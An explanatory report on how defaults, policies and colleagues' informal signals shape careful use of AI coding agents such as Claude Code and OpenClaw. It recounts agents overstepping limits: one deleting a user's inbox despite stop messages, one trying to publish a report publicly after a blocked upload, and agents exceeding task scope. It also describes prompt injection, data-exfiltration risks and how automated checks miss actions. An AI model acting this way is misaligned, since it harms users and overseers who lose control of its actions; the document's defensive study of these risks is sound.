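Willison argued both sides at a San Francisco meetup for Claude Code fans in October 2025. He first argued that people should always let the agent skip its permission prompts, and the audience cheered. He then argued that they should never do so, and nobody cheered. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his slides with notes.

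He made a good case that running Claude Code without permission prompts is both useful and risky. He said it felt like a completely different product, and showed three side projects he had finished that way in 48 hours. The agent completed one in 40 minutes while he had breakfast, with only three further instructions. He also warned about prompt injection, his own term for attacks that hide instructions in text that an AI system reads. He advised assuming that anyone who can get text in front of the agent controls what it does next.

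He concluded that people should live dangerously, but in a sandbox, preferably on somebody else's computer. He had followed much of that advice himself. He ran the breakfast project in a fresh container, a sealed-off software environment, on a separate machine, and another project through Anthropic's cloud service. He began the third in the cloud and later moved it to his laptop, but didn't say how he had isolated it there.

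People in the room could see all of this and hear the cheer. It was a clear sign of an injunctive norm, because it showed everyone present that the rest of the group endorsed skipping approval. The sandbox drew no cheer. Someone who remembered mainly the mood of the evening would have remembered skipping approval but not the sandbox, and Willison thought skipping approval without a sandbox was dangerous.

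A cheer is weak evidence, though. The audience were enthusiasts who had chosen to attend, and the slide was partly a joke. People also rarely cheer when somebody tells them to stop doing something, even if they agree. The only account of the reaction is Willison's, and nobody recorded whether anyone in the audience changed their settings afterwards.

### A caution that spread

In June 2025 Willison also warned about the "lethal trifecta", which is when an AI system has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick such a system into sending the private data out. Nine months later the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) presented the idea as an important model for managing the risks of agents, and described Willison's post as frequently cited.

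Warnings can spread through remarks by respected people, and a catchy name helps them spread, as it did with "vibe coding". The "lethal trifecta" also gives people something to check, as a remark does when it includes a reason. A junior colleague who remembers it can look at his own agent, see that it has customer data, web access and the ability to send messages, and remove one of the three.

But we have evidence only that people repeated the idea. In the same Krebs article, James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme *Risky Business*, said he would not be comfortable running such agents without isolating them first, and that many people just start one on their laptop. Wu's survey found a similar gap between developers' worries and the precautions they took.

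### OpenClaw

OpenClaw was a larger test of how much warnings influence people. The developer Peter Steinberger released this free, open-source agent in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read email, browse the web, run programs and send messages, and it becomes more useful as its owner gives it more access.

*OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), an article for Fortune, quotes Ben Seri of Zafran Security, who advised people to experiment as if they were handling explosives in a chemistry lab. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw for now. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, searched the internet and found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to strangers, who could have read the owners' passwords and months of their private messages.

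Users could also see much enthusiasm at the same time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called OpenClaw "the next ChatGPT", and OpenAI hired its creator, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy called agents of this kind an "awesome, exciting new layer" of AI and praised a smaller alternative that is easier to audit and runs everything in containers by default. As with vibe coding, people can repeat his enthusiasm more easily than his preference for containers.

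Experts even disagreed about the principle of letting AI systems act without human oversight. Goldman reports a survey of 1,200 security professionals by Ivanti, a security software company, in which 77% were at least somewhat comfortable with it. Ivanti's security chief thought they should be less comfortable. An employee who asked someone in the security department about OpenClaw could easily have come away reassured.

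Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) reports that in early February 2026 the South Korean technology firms Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told employees, including developers, not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao's notice covered its networks and work devices. According to the Korean outlet Bizhankook, the companies had concluded that their security systems couldn't control an agent with access to internal systems. The notices went out before the articles in Fortune and Krebs appeared, so those warnings did not prompt them, and no report names an expert whose remark did.

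Seri and Shea-Blymyer had expected large companies to adopt unsupervised agents slowly, while hobbyists found out what could go wrong. The Korean notices suggest that hobbyist and workplace use were already hard to separate, because a company has little reason to forbid a tool that none of its staff would bring to work.

Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use kept growing despite the warnings. The bans applied only to staff at a few companies, while the growth was among users in general, so it doesn't show that the bans failed. The warnings may also have had an effect. Use might have grown faster without them, and some people may have heeded the experts by isolating the agent instead of avoiding it, though the sources don't include a count of those people.

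Late that February, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described connecting OpenClaw to her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox and kept going, despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer. Krebs on Security retold the story as a warning, and it is a useful one because it shows that an instruction to ask first is not a safeguard. But readers could also see that an AI safety professional had tried the agent on her own inbox, and some will have taken that as a sign that trying it was reasonable.

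The Korean technology site Digital Today reports that Kakao let customers connect OpenClaw to its services, including a calendar, maps and a tool for messaging oneself, and limited the connection with a token that expires after ten minutes. Letting customers risk their own calendars is compatible with protecting the company's secrets, but doing both sent two signals. A Kakao developer who wanted to use OpenClaw at work could now point out that the company considered it safe enough for the public.

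## Using informal signals alongside policies and default settings

An employer that wants people to use agents carefully can write a policy, choose the agents' default settings, or try to influence what colleagues show and tell each other. Default settings work fastest because people follow them without doing anything. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An engineer who wants to approve each action herself now has to change a setting.

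### What a default can do

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code mainly because many people seemed to approve actions without reading the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

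The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Reviewing a plan takes one decision about a whole task, while dozens of permission prompts interrupt people during other work. People may still judge an agent's requests carefully if the requests are rare and about something they can assess.

To compare people with the automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

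The check missed only six commands that a tester caught, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but with all the interruptions.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the test conditions probably made people look worse at catching bad commands than they are. The testers had no live database or customers of their own to protect, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them. But even if people stopped three times as many bad commands in their real jobs, they would stop only about 41%, less than half the share the check stopped.

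Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people may choose manual approval because they work on riskier systems.

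In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), who had warned about agents for months, accepted the main finding and agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the check, and asked for more independent confirmation. He could not see how any check would stop a malicious software package that the project's own instructions tell the agent to run.

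Willison also quoted Anthropic staff who had told him that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. This informal signal came from experts on the tool and probably reassured many readers. But auto mode is also the default for Anthropic's staff, so their near-universal use of it may mostly reflect how few people change a default.

### What the automated check cannot know

An agent can do damage without running anything that looks dangerous if it does more than the user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode's safety check missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's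 history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An independent test found a bigger gap. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents routine maintenance tasks with loosely worded requests. One request was to delete old experiment files, without saying whose, and the agent should have deleted only the user's own. When agents went beyond the correct scope, the products' automated checks approved 54% to 93% of those actions, with Claude Code at the lower end.

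The checks could hardly have done better, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. With one added sentence that stated the limits, the checks approved only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and blocked legitimate work less often. When the request stated the limits from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

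Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the answer key, so ordinary users would do worse. Still, the most useful safeguard in the test was a clear request, which no default setting can supply. People learn to word requests largely by seeing how others do it.

### Rules written for the agent

Teams can write such limits down once for everybody in a shared instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file sits in the project's main folder, and the agent reads it at the start of a session. Its written rules apply by default, and it can also pass on an expert's personal habits to people who have never met the expert.

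In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy posted what he called "a few random notes" from several weeks of coding with Claude, as quoted by Agentpedia. He complained that models make wrong assumptions and carry on without checking them. Another developer turned the notes into a single instruction file. Multica now offers it as *Karpathy-Inspired Claude Code Guidelines*, on a page that also advertises Multica's software. Anyone can copy the file into a project, where Karpathy's remarks then guide the agents of everyone working on it. This spreads caution, but the notes describe the faults of early 2026 models, and copies of the file don't update as models change.

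Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular public projects and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. About 3% of these projects shared at least one paragraph word for word with projects of two or more other owners. Some of that text came from software that generates such files, so developers did not copy all of it from one another.

In these files, 74% of the instructions had no stated reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any rule. AI models did the counting and often disagreed with the human reviewer about a rule's subject, so the figures are approximate. As with the senior engineer's remark, a newcomer can't tell whether an unexplained rule applies to an unusual case.

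These files also seldom cover security. *Agent READMEs* (Li and Kashiwa, 2025) found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 files, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that security made up about 1% of clear, actionable instructions.

Agents follow many of the instructions. Voria and colleagues checked the instructions against the code agents later wrote and found that agents complied more often than not, though they followed some rules consistently and others never. Part of that split is an artefact, because a quarter of the rules could be tested on only one piece of work and so could score only 0% or 100%. In a controlled test, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents followed instructions well, but the files did not clearly help them complete more tasks and raised costs by over 20%.

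Following a written rule can also do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents the same 278-word rules file, which told them to add a safeguard but also to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. The fourth followed the safeguard rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Three of the agents also worked on tasks that tempted them to cross a forbidden boundary, with a filter in place. They tried to cross it in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked every attempt. These numbers are too small to show whether the file made agents behave better, but they show that the filter worked without the agents' cooperation.

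A team can turn some of its written rules into that kind of barrier. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, looked for built-in Claude Code controls that matched the security rules in 481 public instruction files. Between 4% and 16% of the rules had a match, depending on how strictly Yan defined one. A rule against running a particular command has an exact match because the user can set the software to refuse it, but no control matches a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because the model must decide what counts as a secret. Teams with programmers could enforce more of the rules by writing their own checks.

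Nothing shows the person writing the file which rules the software enforces and which depend on how the model reads them. Colleagues who have seen the rule in the file may relax because they assume that something enforces it.

### Which choices each lever can reach

| Choice | Default settings | Written policy | Informal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve each action | Settle most of it, for everyone at once | Can require a person to review high-stakes changes | Matter mainly when somebody considers changing the default |
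| What to delegate | Can keep agents out of live systems | Can forbid certain tasks | Show which tasks people hand over and how they word the limits |
| What data to share | Can restrict folders, logins and websites | Can define what is confidential | Show whether people look inside a file before sharing it |
| When to stop the agent | Can hand control back after repeated blocks | Hard to specify in advance | Show what an agent going wrong looks like |
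| Whether to report a mishap | Can record blocked actions | Can name a contact and promise no punishment | Show what happened to the last person who spoke up |

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But the check is for dangerous actions, so it won't catch an agent that is safely building the wrong thing. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

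People also get fewer chances to notice. In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

An employer should probably start with the settings. If manual approval wears people out, a respected engineer will eventually recommend turning it off, and this will save everyone time. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. Garner Health imposed auto mode on all 550 employees through centrally managed settings. In a company that has done this, an engineer who says "I just let it run" is describing a much safer habit than a year earlier, and a newcomer who copies it without asking questions does less harm.

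Where users can change a default, it also needs protection from informal advice, because one remark about how much faster bypass mode is can persuade someone to switch. Claude Code lets administrators prevent this by fixing the mode for the whole organisation. Employers still need their staff's help with the remaining choices, which depend on what people know and notice.

### Security champions

Many organisations already try to spread caution through colleagues, such as security champions. These are ordinary employees who take extra training, help their teams with security and pass problems back to the specialists. Software practitioners quoted in *DASP* (2022) said having someone in such a role pushes developers to think about the security consequences of their decisions. The review *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) describes champions who lead by example and can help correct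 a flawed policy from below.

The sources on security champions mostly give opinions about what champions should achieve. Where companies publish results, the comparisons are poor. KnowBe4's *Purina's Champions Program Is the Best I Have Seen* reports that employee groups with a champion clicked on simulated phishing emails half as often as other groups. KnowBe4 sells security training. Purina had also recruited champions who were already friendly towards security, so their groups may have been more careful before the programme began.

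In *Caring Not Scaring*, Menges, Hielscher and colleagues (2023) studied a programme that shows what can go wrong. A German manufacturer with more than 20,000 employees trained 17 young apprentices as champions in a three-day workshop. Managers picked one from each site, and the company preferred those who were best at their jobs, but nobody asked their colleagues whom they would listen to.

The experts from outside the company contradicted each other about password managers and incident handling. One warned that attackers can easily read private data on public Wi-Fi, although encryption now largely prevents this. Another advised browsing through Tor, an anonymity tool that many websites don't work with, and an apprentice concluded that Tor would protect a social media account.

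Three months later, 13 of the 16 apprentices who replied considered themselves security champions. Seven of the 13 said they didn't have enough time for the role, and only one apprentice had given the planned talk to colleagues. The study has no comparison group and can't show whether anyone else in the company became more careful. It does show that a company can recruit people willing to promote security but give them bad advice and no working hours for the role.

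Advice about agents goes out of date faster than advice about Wi-Fi, as the switch to auto mode showed, so someone has to be responsible for it, put a date on it and tell the champions when it changes.

### Practices worth trying, and how good the evidence is

No one in the trials described so far worked with AI agents, so these practices all come from other settings. They are listed roughly in order of the strength of the evidence.

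Organisations could tell supervisors what their teams heard from them, though the evidence for this is moderate for factories and weak for agents. In Zohar and Polachek's trial, two short feedback sessions improved the results of outside safety audits, but a similar programme in a hospital left workarounds unchanged. For agents, someone outside the team could ask its members how much speed and checking had seemed to matter in their last conversation with their manager, then show the manager the answers in private.

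These ratings matter most where output targets compete with caution. Anthropic says that users of auto mode in its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose to adopt it, so the mode may not have caused all of the gain, but a figure like that can easily become a target. If a company counts pull requests every week and mentions careful review once a year, its staff will know that it cares more about output. The ratings can reveal this problem, but only senior managers can change the target.

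Organisations can let colleagues choose the messengers. There is moderate evidence that this gets people to adopt a recommended practice, with a median gain of about 11 percentage points in medical trials, but very little evidence on whether it prevents harm. The question to colleagues should be specific, such as whom they would ask about giving an agent access to a database, because asking for the best engineer would invite prestige bias. Volunteers and managers' favourites are easier to find, but the trial evidence for using them is weaker.

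The chosen person can still be wrong, so before the company relies on her, a security specialist should look at how she runs her own agents and correct what is out of date. The specialist may learn something from her, since she may have found a safer arrangement than the official one. When the chosen person gives advice, she should explain her reasons so that colleagues can notice when it doesn't fit their case.

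**Ideally, each team would have at least two messengers**, although the evidence for this is weak. The most direct test, the trial with farmers in Malawi, concerned a laborious new technique, so it applies better to building sandboxes than to changing a setting. A company of 10,000 with two messengers in every team of 12 would need nearly 1,700 messengers. Giving each of them six hours' training would take about 10,000 working hours, so it would make sense to start with teams whose agents can reach live systems or customer data.

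**Experts can make the safe parts of their practice visible.** The evidence for this is weak and mostly observational, such as the study of hand washing in Chicago. An engineer sharing her screen could briefly say where the agent runs and what it can access. She could also read an agent's plan aloud and say what she would change. People already push back on plans, so reviewing them may be an easier habit to pass on than reading every prompt.

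Novices may give agents as much freedom as an admired engineer does without watching them as closely. Experienced users interrupt their agents more often, and a newcomer may not know when to do so. Sometimes the admired engineer does not watch closely either. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it by checking actions more closely. These developers more often approved actions without close review. Only 20% of all the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. A company should therefore find out how its admired engineers supervise agents before holding them up as examples.

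**Talking openly about mishaps** has the weakest evidence. No trial has tested it with AI agents, and in Wu's survey, developers who knew of incidents were less careful about approvals than those who didn't. A story probably helps more if the teller ends with what they now do differently, such as a changed setting, because colleagues can copy that.

Automated checks give staff stories to tell about AI risk, because each block leaves a record. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic described three blocks from its own offices, including one in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Stories are easier to tell when nobody was hurt and the software was at fault.

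But many blocks are false alarms, and repeated stories of near misses that ended well can teach people that the check always works. NASA's engineers drew a similar conclusion from the shuttle's second O-ring. It would be wise to include some stories in which the check failed.

### When planned influence becomes manipulation

If a company asked a senior engineer to mention, as if in passing, that she always uses a sandbox, her colleagues would take the remark seriously because it seemed unguarded. The method depends on their being mistaken about why she spoke, which makes it manipulation even if the advice is good.

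It would also damage the trust it relies on, because colleagues who found out would have reason to doubt her other casual remarks, including a real warning that an agent had just deleted her files.

Staging a colleague's remark differs from setting a default because a user can look up a default, read the published reasons for it and often change it, but nobody can look up whether a remark was staged. A defender of staged remarks could reply that employers shape norms all the time, through hiring, praise and the choice of default settings, and that few people notice. Defaults can also serve the interests of whoever sets them. Anthropic benefits if its agents work for longer, and an employer benefits if its staff produce more.

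The remedy is for the company to announce who the messengers are, what training they had and what it asked them to do. The men who promoted safer sex in American bars wore a badge that invited questions, and the programme still seems to have worked. Openness may reduce the messengers' influence, as some researchers suspect, but an employer that respects its staff should accept that.

Messengers also need to be free to criticise the company's rules and AI itself. If an engineer thinks a rule is unworkable, her colleagues will notice that she doesn't follow it. *Find Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Bentham's Gaze, 2017) argues that champions can be effective only if the policy is workable, and that employees should help to shape it.

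Staff may also fear that messengers report on them. The head of information security at the German manufacturer wanted the apprentices to ask around their sites once a month for security topics. He felt the need to add that he would not blame employees. A clear rule would be that messengers pass on problems without naming anyone.

### A trial that could settle some of this

A large company could test these practices on its own staff. It would randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals, because a messenger's remarks reach the whole team and would also influence any members in the comparison group. Every team would keep the same policy and default settings, so the trial would measure what informal influence adds to them.

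The company should measure the outcome from logs, for example as the share of staff who ran an agent outside a sandbox with all checks turned off in a given four weeks. Suppose that share is 25% and a drop to 18% would justify the expense. These numbers are illustrative, as is the assumed team size of 12.

1. If people behaved independently of their teammates, each arm of the trial would need about 537 people. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ 0.07².
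2. Teammates resemble each other, so twelve people from one team provide less information than twelve strangers. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. At 0.10, a tenth of the variation lies between teams, and the trial needs 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.10 = 2.1 times as many people.
3. That makes about 1,128 people in each arm, or 94 teams, and 188 teams with 2,256 people altogether.

The correlation within teams is the least certain number, because threshold and cascade models suggest that nearly identical teams can end up with very different habits. If it were 0.20, each arm would need 144 teams. Detecting a drop as small as 25% to 21.5% would take about 400 teams per arm, so the trial would need nearly every team in a company of 10,000.

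The same 188 teams could test two practices at once, nominated messengers and feedback for supervisors. A quarter of the teams would get messengers, a quarter feedback for their supervisors, a quarter both and a quarter neither, so each practice would have 94 teams with it and 94 without. This works if neither practice changes the effect of the other. Testing whether they reinforce each other would take about four times as many teams.

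All teams should name their trusted colleagues before the draw. The company would then know who the messengers would have been in the comparison teams, and could check whether the nominees were already more careful than everybody else. It should also keep teams that work closely together in the same group, because advice that reaches the comparison teams would make the practices look less effective than they are.

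The company should tell staff that the trial is running and promise not to use the logs for discipline. This is fair, and it also protects the results, because people who fear punishment may move their riskiest work to personal laptops, and the logs would show an improvement that had not happened. The company could also use an anonymous survey to ask staff about their AI use outside company systems, and about what they believe their colleagues do and approve of.

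The trial should last at least a year, to see whether new habits survive after the attention fades. Product defaults will probably change during that time. This would affect both groups, so it would not bias the comparison, but it could make unsafe use rarer and so harder to study. If the starting rate of unsafe use were 15% and the practices cut it by the same proportion, each group would need about 175 teams.

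Even a trial of this size probably could not show that fewer customers' records leaked, because serious accidents are too rare. The company could count smaller events, such as files restored from backup or passwords replaced after an agent exposed them. But those counts depend on people reporting mishaps, and the programme is meant to increase reporting, so a successful programme could make the figures look worse.
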